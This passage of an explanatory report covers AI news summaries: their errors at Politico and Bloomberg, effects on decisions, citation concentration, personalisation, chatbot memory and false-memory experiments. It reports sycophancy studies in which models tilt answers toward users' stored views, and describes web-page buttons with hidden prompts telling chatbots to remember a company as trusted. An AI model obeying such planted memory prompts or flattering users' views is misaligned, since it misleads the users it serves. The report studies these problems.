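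Most public information about the errors and the ruling comes from the union or its members, who had an interest in the outcome. Evidence from management supports their account, since Politico's product team corrected the Roe v. Wade error and some others, and Schatz acknowledged under questioning that some of the output was wrong. But staff chose the examples, and neither side seems to have published how many reports the tool wrote or how many contained errors. The case shows that a tool limited to one publisher's own reporting can still make serious mistakes, but not how often it does.

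### Bloomberg's corrections

In early 2025 the financial news company Bloomberg began placing AI-written key points at the top of most stories. Each summary covered a single finished article, but by the end of March Bloomberg had corrected at least three dozen of that year's summaries, according to a New York Times report quoted in Roush (2025), *Bloomberg has a rocky start with AI summaries*.

In one case, a Bloomberg article correctly reported that Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but its summary was wrong about when a broader round of tariffs would follow. The Washington Times (2025) found at least 20 stories from which Bloomberg had removed a summary. One summary wrongly stated that the United Steelworkers union opposed the plans of a steel mill's owner.

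Bloomberg told the Times that 99% of its AI summaries met its editorial standards. That is compatible with the 36 corrections, because 36 faulty summaries would be 1% of 3,600. But corrections include only the mistakes somebody noticed, and the 99% depends on what Bloomberg counts as a fault.

Bloomberg also said its journalists had full control over whether a summary appeared. Staff disputed this and told Darcy (2025) they could not stop the tool from publishing errors (*Bloomberg and the Bots*).

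### When a summary changes a decision

Lee and colleagues, who found that summaries of company filings lose much of their context, also measured how often such summaries changed investment decisions.

The researchers used 300 quarterly filings and 297 transcripts of investor calls, all from large American companies in the first three quarters of the 2025 financial year. They took only the section of each filing in which management discusses the results. GPT-5.4-mini reduced each document to 20 bullet points, or about 4% to 5% of its length.

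Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 then acted as investors. They read either the full document or the summary and estimated how likely the share was to lose more than 5% over the next quarter, gain more than 5%, or stay in between. Each model read each text three times, and the researchers averaged its estimates. The most likely outcome counted as its decision:

*flip rate = documents for which the decision changes after summarising ÷ all documents*

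Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance of a loss, 45% of little change and 35% of a gain after reading the full document, but 20%, 35% and 45% after reading the summary. The decision changes from "little change" to "gain", although only 10 percentage points have moved. The researchers therefore also measured the size of the shift, which averaged about 15 points for the filings, compared with 5 points when the models read the full text again.

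Some flips happen by chance because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. The first row of the table shows how often this happened without any summary.

| What the models read | Flip rate, filings | Flip rate, calls |
|---|---|---|
| The full text again | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| An ordinary summary | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A merger of two models' summaries | 25.6% | 21.7% |
| A summary written with instructions to keep context | 21.2% | 22.1% |
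| The better of two such summaries, chosen by an AI agent | 19.5% | 19.9% |

Ordinary summaries changed nearly a third of the decisions on filings, more than four times the rate from rereading alone. To find out why, Lee and colleagues added missing facts back to the summaries that had changed a decision. Restoring caveats and comparisons brought back the original decision in 37% of these filings, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of routine or randomly chosen facts. Lost context therefore caused some of the changes but doesn't explain most of them.

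For the remedy in the last row, two models, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each write a summary that keeps context. An AI agent then looks for where the summaries differ, searches the document for the relevant passages and chooses the summary that exaggerates less. It cannot edit either summary, because edits made the results worse in early trials.

In one call, the defence company Lockheed Martin said it could not yet quantify its opportunities from the Golden Dome missile defence programme, and warned that older programmes might cause further losses. One summary listed Golden Dome among the main new sources of growth and left out the warning. The agent chose the other summary, which kept both qualifications.

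Choosing between two summaries raised the cost of processing all the filings from $6.69 to $9.07, but it did not reduce flips significantly more than the instruction to keep context. On the calls, where ordinary summaries lost less context, the benefit of that instruction was small enough to be due to chance. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can try a similar instruction at no extra cost, for example by asking it to give the comparison or condition that belongs with each figure.

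A changed decision is not necessarily worse, since the full document can also lead to a bad forecast. When the researchers tried the agent's method in a commercial forecasting product, the correlation between predicted and actual share returns was 8.3% higher than with the full documents and 23.8% higher than with ordinary summaries. Good summaries may therefore help by removing distractions.

Models made all the decisions in the main test, so human analysts might react differently. Trade articles are also much shorter than filings. A 400-word report cut to 4% of its length would leave 16 words, so the results are more relevant to a one-line notification than to a paragraph. In a similar test for the steriliser recall, some practice managers would read the newsletter and others only the summary, and all of them would then say whether they would keep using their machine.

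### Do AI systems overlook small titles?

*Which journalists and news outlets are most cited by AI answer engines?* (Ponsford, 2026), an article in the British trade magazine Press Gazette, gives reason for optimism about small publications. It analyses data from Muck Rack, which runs a database for public relations firms. Muck Rack submitted millions of queries to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity and collected 15 million citations, about a quarter of them to journalism.

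Specialist journalists and publications were cited often. Only two of the 18 journalists listed as frequently cited write for general news outlets. The Guardian was the most cited British publication, but Homes and Gardens came second, and the list of publications included ten business titles, two of them about the coffee trade.

The ranking depends heavily on the questions Muck Rack asked. If many were about particular industries, trade titles would appear more often than if they had been about politics. The ranking also covers only the most successful titles, so it doesn't show how many others the systems never cite. An earlier Muck Rack report looks less favourable to small publishers. According to Axios, the most cited outlets in that report included Reuters, the Financial Times, Time and the Associated Press, and most of the leading ones had partnerships with OpenAI.

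Academic research also suggests that citations favour a small group of outlets. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, compared AI citations with website traffic in 76 countries, using an index that regulators apply to company mergers:

*concentration = the sum of each outlet's squared percentage share*

If four outlets each have 25% of the traffic, the index is 4 × 25² = 2,500. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, it is 70² + 3 × 10² = 5,200, or 2.08 times as high. By coincidence, Gemini's citations were also 2.08 times as concentrated as traffic in the median country. Grok had the lowest ratio, at 1.23, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews were in between.

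These results are compatible with Muck Rack's. The outlet that AI systems cited most was also the one with the most traffic in only 21 of the 76 countries, so the systems can rely on a narrow set of sources that includes some specialist titles with modest audiences. But Carragher took the list of outlets from Wikipedia and its sister database Wikidata, so a newsletter with no entry in either would be missing. The questions were also mainly in English and leaned towards the United States. Carragher acknowledges that some extra concentration may be unavoidable, because an AI answer has room for only a few sources.

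Studies of general news have had similar results. In *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, the British think tank IPPR put 100 news queries to four AI tools. ChatGPT used The Guardian in 58% of its answers and never used the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used the BBC in 52.5% of theirs. In *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*, Nielsen (2026) used these results to calculate the same kind of index as Carragher and concluded that people who find news through AI draw on a narrower range of outlets. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did.

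### The same model through different products

The sources can also depend on how someone reaches the model. The public can use ChatGPT through a website and app, while other companies build its models into their own products through a programming interface, or API. Researchers at the University of Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research compared the website and the API over five weeks, collecting more than 24,000 answers to news questions from German-speaking countries, according to The Decoder.

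| Share of sources cited | Website | API |
|---|---|---|
| Welt and Bild, both owned by Axel Springer | about 13% | 2% |
| Public broadcasters | 34.6% | 12.2% |

Welt was the most cited outlet on ChatGPT's website but ranked 61st through the API, which relied more on Wikipedia and little-known titles. Deutsche Handwerks Zeitung, a newspaper for skilled trades, was one of these titles and appeared far more often through the API than on the website. A trade title might therefore almost never appear on ChatGPT's website but still appear in a briefing app built on the same company's models.

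Axel Springer's licensing deal could explain why its titles did so well on the website, but the study doesn't prove this. Welt and Bild also have large audiences, and the abstract of the original paper, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, reports that the website's sources matched general popularity more closely. It reports no clear or consistent pattern in how traditional news outlets were used.

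Asking for a wider range of sources multiplied the number of sites by 1.9 on the website and by 1.4 through the API, but some of the additional sites were highly partisan and some did not exist. Someone looking for specialist reporting would probably do better to name a trade title than to ask for "diverse sources".

The Hamburg results apply only to German-language news in 2025, and OpenAI changes its system often. But *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) also found a gap between the two routes, this time in shopping advice. ChatGPT's public interface and its API had no website in common in 60.9% of paired answers to the same question. The public interface relied mainly on journalism and product reviews, while the API relied more on manufacturers and brands. If the same applies to dental equipment, an app built on the API might answer a question about steriliser seals from the manufacturer's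 website and miss the engineer's doubts in the newsletter.

None of these studies measured how often AI systems miss a story that only one small publication has reported. Researchers could collect a hundred such stories, ask each system about them through both its public version and its API, and count how many answers cite the original report.

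## Personalisation and filter bubbles

Personalisation can mean selecting different items for different people or rewriting the same item in different words for each of them. The Reuters Institute's *How audiences think about news personalisation in the AI era* (2025) points out that publishers have used selection for years, for instance in tailored newsletters, and that generative AI now lets them adapt the format of each story as well.

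### Why rewriting is harder to notice

Suppose a briefing app serves a dental practice owner who mostly asks about costs and a dental nurse who mostly asks about safety. If the app selects stories based on those interests, the nurse's briefing might include a steriliser recall while the owner's leaves it out.

When the item is rewritten for each reader, the owner and the nurse both get it. The owner reads, "A manufacturer is recalling some steriliser door seals but considers machines with other seals safe to use." The nurse reads, "Steam has escaped from sterilisers at three practices, and a repair engineer suspects a fault that may affect other lots." The newsletter supports both sentences, but the owner will probably keep using a machine with other seals, while the nurse may want to switch it off.

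The owner could discover a missing item by looking at the newsletter or the nurse's screen. When the app rewrites an item instead, the subject and link stay the same, so the owner and the nurse may assume they have read the same report until they disagree about the machine. Routine checks can also miss the difference. Both briefings would get the same diversity score if it were based on counts of topics and outlets, and both would pass a sentence-by-sentence check for faithfulness. To find the difference, someone would have to compare the versions, and usually only the company behind the app has them all.

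How a rewrite affects readers depends on what it changes. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), replacing words in liberal news articles with synonyms had no detectable effect on readers, but changing how the articles presented the issue made conservative readers judge them differently on all four measures related to trust. The aim was to make news acceptable across party lines, but an app could use the same technique to please each reader.

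### How clicks can narrow a briefing

Selection can feed on itself. The software shows more of what a user clicks, which gives the user more chances to click on it.

Suppose a dentist's briefing is 50% about implants, 30% about practice management and 20% about equipment safety. The dentist clicks on 30% of the items about implants, 20% of those about management and 10% of those about safety. After each round, the software sets new shares:

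*new share = old share × click rate ÷ the sum of these products for all topics*

In the first round the products are 0.15, 0.06 and 0.02, which add up to 0.23. The new share for implants is 0.15 ÷ 0.23, or about 65%.

| | Implants | Management | Safety | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.49 bits |
| After one round | 65% | 26% | 9% | 1.21 bits |
| After two rounds | 76% | 20% | 3% | 0.93 bits |

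Entropy measures how evenly the briefing covers the topics:

*entropy = −(sum of each share × its base-2 logarithm)*

It is 0 if one topic fills the whole briefing and about 1.58 bits if three topics have equal shares.

The dentist's interests never changed, since the click rates stayed the same throughout. But equipment safety has shrunk from four items in a 20-item briefing to less than one. A low click rate is also a poor guide to importance. Most safety notices concern machines the dentist doesn't own, so it makes sense to ignore them, but a notice about the dentist's own steriliser would matter.

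The model leaves out several things that would slow or stop the narrowing. Many systems explore by deliberately including items the user hasn't shown an interest in. If the software reserved 30% of every briefing for exploration and divided it equally among the topics, safety would still fill about 15% of the briefing after two rounds and could never fall below 10%. The dentist may also tire of implants, ask for safety news or read the newsletter itself. Narrowness isn't always a fault. People subscribe to a trade title because it covers one subject.

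More realistic tests show the same tendency. In *Understanding the Information Cocoon*, Wang, Huang and Sang (2025) ran seven news recommendation models for several rounds on reading histories from Microsoft News and a Norwegian newspaper. Most of the models recommended a narrower range of topics as the rounds went on. But the researchers simulated the clicks, so the results don't account for real readers getting bored or looking elsewhere.

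### What a chatbot remembers

Chatbots can personalise answers using memory, a store of information about the user that carries over from one conversation to the next. In ChatGPT it works roughly like this:

1. A user mentions something in passing, such as running a dental practice, or asks the chatbot to remember it.
2. The model writes a short note and sends it to a memory tool.
3. In a later conversation, the software gives the model stored notes along with the new question.
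4. The model bases its answer on the question, the notes and any pages it has retrieved.

Memory of this kind adds text for the model to read rather than retraining it, so a note from one conversation can affect an answer about something else. Other systems search old transcripts or build a detailed profile that predicts the user's preferences, according to Miranda Bogen's *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. Bogen runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group.

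*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under European privacy law and donated it. Of these memories, 84 (4%) followed a message that asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without a detectable request. The researchers looked for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked.

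About 52% of the memories contained psychological information about the user, and 28% contained personal data as European law defines it. GPT-4o labelled the personal data and agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, so the 28% is approximate. The memories were mostly faithful, with 84% based directly on what the user had written.

ChatGPT's memory can mislead even when it accurately records what a user said. Suppose the practice owner once complained, after a false alarm, that equipment warnings are always exaggerated. If ChatGPT saves this as the owner's opinion, that memory could influence its summary of a real recall a year later.

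Other companies may also try to write to a chatbot's memory. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (Tow Center, Columbia Journalism Review, April 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies inside "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts told the model to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Someone who pressed such a button on a steriliser manufacturer's website might get a sound summary of the page, followed by months of answers that favour the manufacturer.

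Users can inspect and delete memories, but deletion may be unreliable. Bogen's team found that systems sometimes indicated that a memory had been deleted, and only further questioning showed that it hadn't. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT couldn't, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

### Memory and agreement

A chatbot that knows a user's opinions may repeat them back. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery *sycophancy*. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it "memory-induced sycophancy" when the user's stored beliefs influence an answer that should be neutral and factual.

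The Tow Center's account relies partly on *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025). For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then tested how models answered with and without this history.

One test used ten personal dilemmas from Reddit in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Without any history, Gemini 2.5 Pro found no fault with the writer in 30% of its answers. Adding a memory profile of the student raised that rate by about 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, while GPT-5.1 showed no significant change.

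The other test is more relevant to news. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained possible government policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. Access to a student's history made no significant difference on average. The explanations moved towards the student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. When the inference was very accurate, the explanations moved by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

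Columbia Journalism Review describes this as aligning "a news update" with the user's politics, but the students rated policy explanations, not news. The article notes that no study had directly tested how personalisation affects how chatbots present news and news sources. The researchers had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the commercial memory features directly.

Two other studies suggest that chatbots adjust their answers to a user's politics even when the user hasn't asked them to. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions about other subjects. ChatGPT's answers varied with the political views it had inferred. Without those statements, its answers were most like those it gave to left-leaning users.

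*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that models' answers shifted about eight times as far for someone who claimed to be a conservative Republican as for someone who claimed to be a progressive Democrat. This may be because the default answers already lean left, leaving less room to move in that direction. If so, a conservative who turns memory on may see a bigger change than a progressive.

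Personalisation can also make a model's answers less accurate. In *When Personalization Misleads*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that a model answers correctly without the user's history but incorrectly with it. They also simulated learning, with small models as pupils and larger ones as teachers. Pupils whose teacher had access to a user's history were on average 10.5% less accurate afterwards. The teachers had 7 to 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the size of the effect may not apply to today's chatbots. The same kind of error could still affect specialist details. If the owner had once typed that the recall covered lot 50, a personalised answer might repeat that number instead of the correct one.

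### Pariser's claim and the evidence

A filter bubble forms when a system narrows what a person sees by repeatedly selecting what matches their past interests or views. Eli Pariser coined the term, and his 2011 book made it famous. He argued that search engines, recommendation systems and social networks could reduce people's exposure to different viewpoints by filtering information for each user. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) summarises the debate that followed. Critics replied that people avoid opposing views less than the theory assumes, and that the huge choice online also helps those who want variety.

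Large studies of YouTube mostly support critics of the filter bubble idea. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) cites recent audits that found only very mild political narrowing and no "rabbit holes" leading to extremist videos. People who watched extreme material tended to choose it themselves when it was on offer. In another experiment, which used automated accounts to imitate real viewers, YouTube's recommendations steered the accounts with extreme tastes towards more moderate videos. Researchers still disagree about whether YouTube favours one political side.

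Results from other platforms are more mixed. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) examined a "For You" feed, in which software picks the posts. The feed boosted right-leaning posts by 22% for left-leaning users and by 25% for right-leaning users. This was a general slant rather than a filter bubble, because the boost was about the same for both groups. But the feed also reduced left-leaning posts by 17% for right-leaning users, with no significant change for left-leaning users, so only the right-leaning users were in something like a bubble.

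Personalisation can also affect the comments shown with an item. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) compared what 22 accounts saw beneath the same videos. The researchers labelled 4,256 comments by political leaning on 14 videos where the order of comments differed strongly between accounts. The results were inconsistent, although TikTok may have placed right-leaning comments higher for conservative accounts on some videos. Where this happens, two people can watch the same video and form different ideas of what the public thinks.

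All these studies concern politics on platforms with huge audiences. A specialist's filter bubble might form around a supplier, a treatment or a school of thought, and these audits would not detect it.

### Experiments with language models

Sharma and colleagues ran an early test of whether people search more narrowly when they use a chatbot. They asked 115 Americans to research a disputed subject, such as student debt relief, and write a short essay. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with both drawing on the same balanced set of documents. The researchers counted how many queries favoured the person's existing view and how many opposed it. With ordinary search, favourable queries outnumbered opposing ones by about 1 percentage point. With the chatbot, the gap was 15 points, or 16 if it also showed its sources.

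This narrowing came from the users, because the chatbot was neutral and didn't personalise its answers. Participants' stated opinions didn't change significantly, and chatbot users' essays were no more one-sided than those of search engine users. However, when participants then read one article for their view and one against it, the chatbot users favoured the agreeable article more strongly. In a second experiment with 213 people, a chatbot biased towards the user's own opinion made searching even more one-sided. The chatbots date from 2023, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

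Ghasemian and colleagues tested the effects of using a language model to select videos. They divided the YouTube histories of 97 American adults from 2021 and 2022 into 9,848 short sessions. For each session, they gave a model summaries of ten videos the person had watched and had it re-rank 30 videos that YouTube would have recommended. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8, and based their main results on right-leaning sessions.

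When the only instruction was to match the person's history, all three models found more relevant videos but narrowed their political range. In YouTube's own order, a like-minded video had a 50% chance of ranking above one that wasn't. The models raised this to 59–71%. The political diversity of the top ten videos, measured as entropy, fell by 11–17%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 also moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up the list, but GPT-5.6 Sol didn't.

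The researchers then added instructions to broaden the range of topics and views and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. All three models now ranked such videos lower than YouTube had, and political diversity returned to roughly YouTube's level, but the models lost most of the gain in relevance.

A few lines of instructions can therefore determine whether a language model narrows what people see. Users normally can't read those instructions, and a company can change them quickly. But no one in the study watched videos from the new rankings, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to them.

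Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, studied another use of the technology, generative recommenders. An ordinary recommender scores each item on a list of candidates, whereas a generative one writes a code for the item it recommends, piece by piece, as a language model writes a sentence. The researchers simulated up to 20,000 shoppers, each played by a language model. In each of 15 rounds, every shopper chose one product from a list, and the researchers then retrained the recommender on all the choices.

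The two generative recommenders narrowed each shopper's range less than two older systems did, and their recommendations to different shoppers became alike more slowly. Larger models were better at keeping niche products among the recommendations, which would help small publications if the same applied to articles.

That is a big assumption, because the products were toys and office supplies. Simulated people can also be poor stand-ins for real ones. *Can AI Debias the News?* compared human readers with simulated ones and found that the simulated readers reacted much more strongly.

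The most relevant result on rewriting comes from *ReLay* (2026), which tested plain-language summaries tailored to individual readers. Models received either a list of facts about the reader or a short life story. The researchers recorded no cases in which GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 reinforced a reader's biases with either method. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what would happen with a political newsletter or a dispute between a manufacturer and an engineer.

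### Does one model make everyone's news alike?

The opposite worry is that if hundreds of millions of people get their summaries from a few models with the same neutral style, their news may become too similar. The browser audit found less slant in summaries, which may also make outlets with distinct voices sound alike.

Research on writing gives some support to this idea. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who used ChatGPT each came up with more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar things to different people.

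Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, criticises training methods that average many people's preferences. If 60% of the people rating a model's answers want directness and 40% want careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct with everyone. An engineer who needs the qualifications then gets an answer suited to someone else. Gârbacea proposes more personalisation, within limits that apply to all users. She regards filter bubbles as a real but manageable risk.

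Personalised AI answers can vary between users on some topics and be nearly the same on others. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues had 800 Americans put the same questions to their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts in spring 2025, with personalisation switched on. For most kinds of recommendation, the answers varied more between users than people had said they wanted in a separate survey. But when asked about cuisines, ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican to 378 of 387 people, Chinese to only three and Vietnamese to one.

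To tell filter bubbles from sameness, researchers would have to measure how varied each person's news is over time and, separately, how similar different people's news is.

| | One person's news over time | Different people's news |
|---|---|---|
| Filter bubbles | Becomes narrower | Becomes less alike |
| Sameness | May stay as varied as before | Becomes more alike |

The comparison has to cover both story selection and wording, because two dentists could receive completely different stories in the same bland tone, or the same five stories with opposite emphasis.

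The method used by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues could be adapted for news, but their measure would count some of the chance variation in a chatbot's answers as personalisation. Each person should therefore ask every question twice, and researchers should also ask it from new accounts with no history. If answers differ more between accounts than between repeats on one account, the chatbot is personalising. If the differences also follow each user's past views, that is evidence of a filter bubble. If all the answers resemble one another more than the original articles do, that would be evidence of sameness.

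For the steriliser recall, a researcher could give 50 dental workers the same newsletter and ask each one's chatbot to summarise it. If the engineer's suspicion appeared only in the summaries for people who worry about safety, that would suggest personalisation. If every summary left it out, the omission would more likely come from how the model generally summarises.

### Letting users steer

One proposed remedy is to show people what the software has inferred about them and let them change it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this with 102 American voters in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* Each person voted 30 political articles up or down, and the system adjusted its recommendations after every vote. Half also had sliders that showed the topics and political leaning of their recommendations and let them change both.

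The researchers scored articles from −2 (very liberal) to +2 (very conservative) and measured extremeness as the average distance from 0. Among people with sliders, extremeness fell by 0.20 overall and by about 0.4 for those whose recommendations started out moderately or highly extreme. It rose by 0.15 for those who started with the mildest recommendations. That increase could be due to chance, although it differed significantly from the small decrease among similar people without sliders. Each of these subgroups had only about 17 people with sliders, so the exact figures are uncertain.

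The less extreme news was not more varied. Political diversity fell by about the same amount in both groups, 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on a scale from 0 to 1. News can become less extreme and less varied at the same time. For example, a list with equal numbers of articles at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has an extremeness of 1.2 and the maximum diversity of 1. If a user moves everything to the centre, both figures drop to 0 because the user now sees only centrist articles.

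The sliders did make people more aware of how narrow their recommendations were, but the experiment took place in late 2021 and lasted about an hour per person, so it provides little evidence of how people would use such controls in a chatbot over several months. Controls over rewriting would also need a different design. A slider can show that 76% of a briefing is about implants, but it can't easily show that a summary has left out the engineer's doubts because of a remark the user made last year. A button that displays the version written without personal data would be more useful, because users could compare the two versions.

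### What audiences want

People are more cautious about personalised news than about personalised entertainment. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, close to half of respondents in 27 markets were comfortable with automatic selection of news. Respondents were more comfortable with it for weather, music and television, and least comfortable with it for social media.

In the comments, people disagree about what personalisation does. Some like it because it saves time or brings them stories they would otherwise have missed. Others fear missing important events or find personalisation inaccurate, like the American who wrote that "the algorithm is always wrong about me".

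Fewer than 30% of respondents were interested in any one AI feature. Summaries and translations were the most popular, ahead of personalised homepages and alerts. Turning text into audio was among the least popular, although it topped publishers' AI plans for 2025. In India, the most popular option was adapting articles to different reading levels. People who avoid the news because they find it hard to understand were more interested in AI features than other news avoiders.

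These preferences suggest that readers want help with reading the news more than they want software to select it for them. But simplifying a text means rewriting it, which can change the emphasis, and readers who welcome an easier version may not expect that.

The survey didn't ask about specialist publications. The closest evidence comes from Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, who asked another 1,200 Americans to write instructions telling a chatbot what to personalise. The most common request, made by 22%, was not to personalise work or professional topics, while 9% wanted personalisation only for work. A single default setting for trade news would displease many readers.

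## What readers learn and remember

A mistake in a summary does harm only if it changes what someone believes or does. A practice manager who knows about the steriliser recall only from a summary has nothing to compare it with, so if the lot number is wrong, they learn the wrong number. A subscriber who read the newsletter on Monday and sees a summary on Wednesday may notice the mistake, or may start to remember the wrong number instead.

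### Twenty summaries of a car accident

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, studied people who already knew the original. They first tested how well AI systems describe a simple event, using two 25-second animated videos. In both, a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian, who falls and gets up again. The only important difference is that one junction has a stop sign and the other a yield sign, the American equivalent of "give way".

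ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite summarised each video five times, producing 20 summaries. The instructions required a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words with nothing invented. The researchers had already listed 19 central details, and the average summary left out 51.6% of them. Nineteen of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

*AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post, reports that each of 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Thirteen got something important wrong, and 12 added material, such as extra vehicles. One stated that the pedestrian never entered the road.

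The models probably left these details out because they failed to recognise what was happening in the pictures, a problem they wouldn't have with a written article. Lack of space can't be the reason, since 300 words is plenty for 25 seconds of video. Two short clips and one set of instructions aren't enough to give a general error rate, and both companies now have stronger models.

### How a wrong detail affected memory

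Sim and colleagues then tested whether a wrong summary changes what people remember. They recruited American adults online, and 328 completed both parts and passed the attention checks. The experiment had three steps:

1. Each person watched one of the two videos.
2. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one. The researchers told some people that an AI system had written it and others that a professional transcriber had.
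3. They answered 12 questions about the video, each with two possible answers. One question asked which sign the car had approached.

ChatGPT wrote all the summaries, but the researchers edited them and deliberately put in the wrong sign. The figures broken down by supposed author come from Khusainov's (2026) Russian article *Flawed AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events*.

| Summary | Correct answers about the sign |
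|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |
| Misleading, supposedly by AI | 46.3% |
| Misleading, supposedly by a person | 43.4% |

The gap of 38.8 percentage points is large. It can also be expressed as a ratio of odds, or as Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions:

*odds ratio = (0.836 ÷ 0.164) ÷ (0.448 ÷ 0.552) ≈ 6.3*

*h = 2 × arcsin √0.836 − 2 × arcsin √0.448 ≈ 0.84*

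By convention, researchers call an *h* of 0.8 or more a large effect.

The misleading summaries did not damage memory of the video as a whole. People averaged 91.4% on the other 11 questions, and 96.6% remembered that the accident happened in daylight, which the summaries didn't mention.

However, part of the gap probably reflects the benefit of the accurate summary, which named the right sign and reminded some people who would otherwise have forgotten it. Someone who had forgotten the sign and trusted the inaccurate summary would give the same wrong answer as someone whose memory had changed. The 44.8% is below the 50% that guessing would produce, but that difference could be due to chance if the two main groups were about the same size. It makes little difference to the subscriber with the wrong lot number in mind whether the summary changed a memory or supplied a missing detail.

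Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) overstates the result in concluding that knowing an AI system wrote the text offered "zero cognitive defense". Each of the two groups that read a misleading summary probably had about 80 people, so the margin of error on the difference between them is around 15 points. A label could help somewhat without this experiment detecting it. The researchers also found no significant link with people's trust in AI or how often they used chatbots.

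The experiment replaced one detail with another, whereas the AI systems in the audit most often erred by leaving things out. So the experiment doesn't show that people who read a summary without the collision would forget the collision.

Psychologists have known for decades that information people receive after an event can alter their account of it. They call this the *misinformation effect*. In 1978 Elizabeth Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns published experiments in which 1,242 people saw slides of a similar accident and some later received false information about the sign. As SmarterArticles points out, the false information distorted memory more when people received it just before the memory test than straight after the slides. Sim and colleagues also gave people the summary just before the questions, so the effect might be smaller if more time passed between the two.

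### From a video to an article or podcast

Nobody watching the videos had a reason to memorise the sign. A practice manager who has checked three machines for seals from lot 15 will probably remember the number better. But an hour-long podcast contains far more details than a 25-second video, and many people listen while driving or cooking. They may only faintly remember the lot number when a summary of the episode gives a different one.

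*Slip Through the Chat*, an earlier experiment with 180 people, used articles as the original source. Some participants received a misleading AI summary or talked to a chatbot that slipped in false details. Hedrih's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* (2026) reports that the misleading chats led to more false memories and fewer correct ones. According to Deccan Herald's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, people who received misleading summaries also retained less true information from what they had read. The chats distorted memory more than misinformation in ordinary text did, possibly because people think about a false detail more when they have to reply to it.

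This makes it more likely that the effect in the video experiment also occurs with trade reports. However, the researchers in both experiments planted the errors, so neither shows how often ordinary AI mistakes affect readers' memories. To test the effect on a niche source, researchers could ask subscribers to read the dental newsletter and, two days later, give them a summary with the right lot number, the wrong one or none. The last group would show how much people forget without help or harm from a summary.

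### Comprehension and depth

Accurate summaries can also leave people understanding less than they would from the original. In an experiment by Etkin and colleagues (2025), people with strong reading skills understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and reports the explanation that summaries often omit details needed for a good understanding.

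Subscribers to a specialist newsletter may resemble these strong readers, because they can follow the full text without help. But reading skill differs from subject knowledge, and a fluent reader who knows little about sterilisers might still learn more from a simple summary than from a technical report.

Simplification does help some readers. Al-Refai and colleagues cite work in which texts simplified by ChatGPT improved students' comprehension and ability to draw inferences. Summaries and simplified versions may therefore help newcomers to a field more than experts.

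Melumad and Yun (2025) compared learning from a language model with learning from a web search. Their seven experiments had more than 10,000 participants and covered subjects such as gardening, health and scams, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*. After learning about a subject, participants wrote advice for others.

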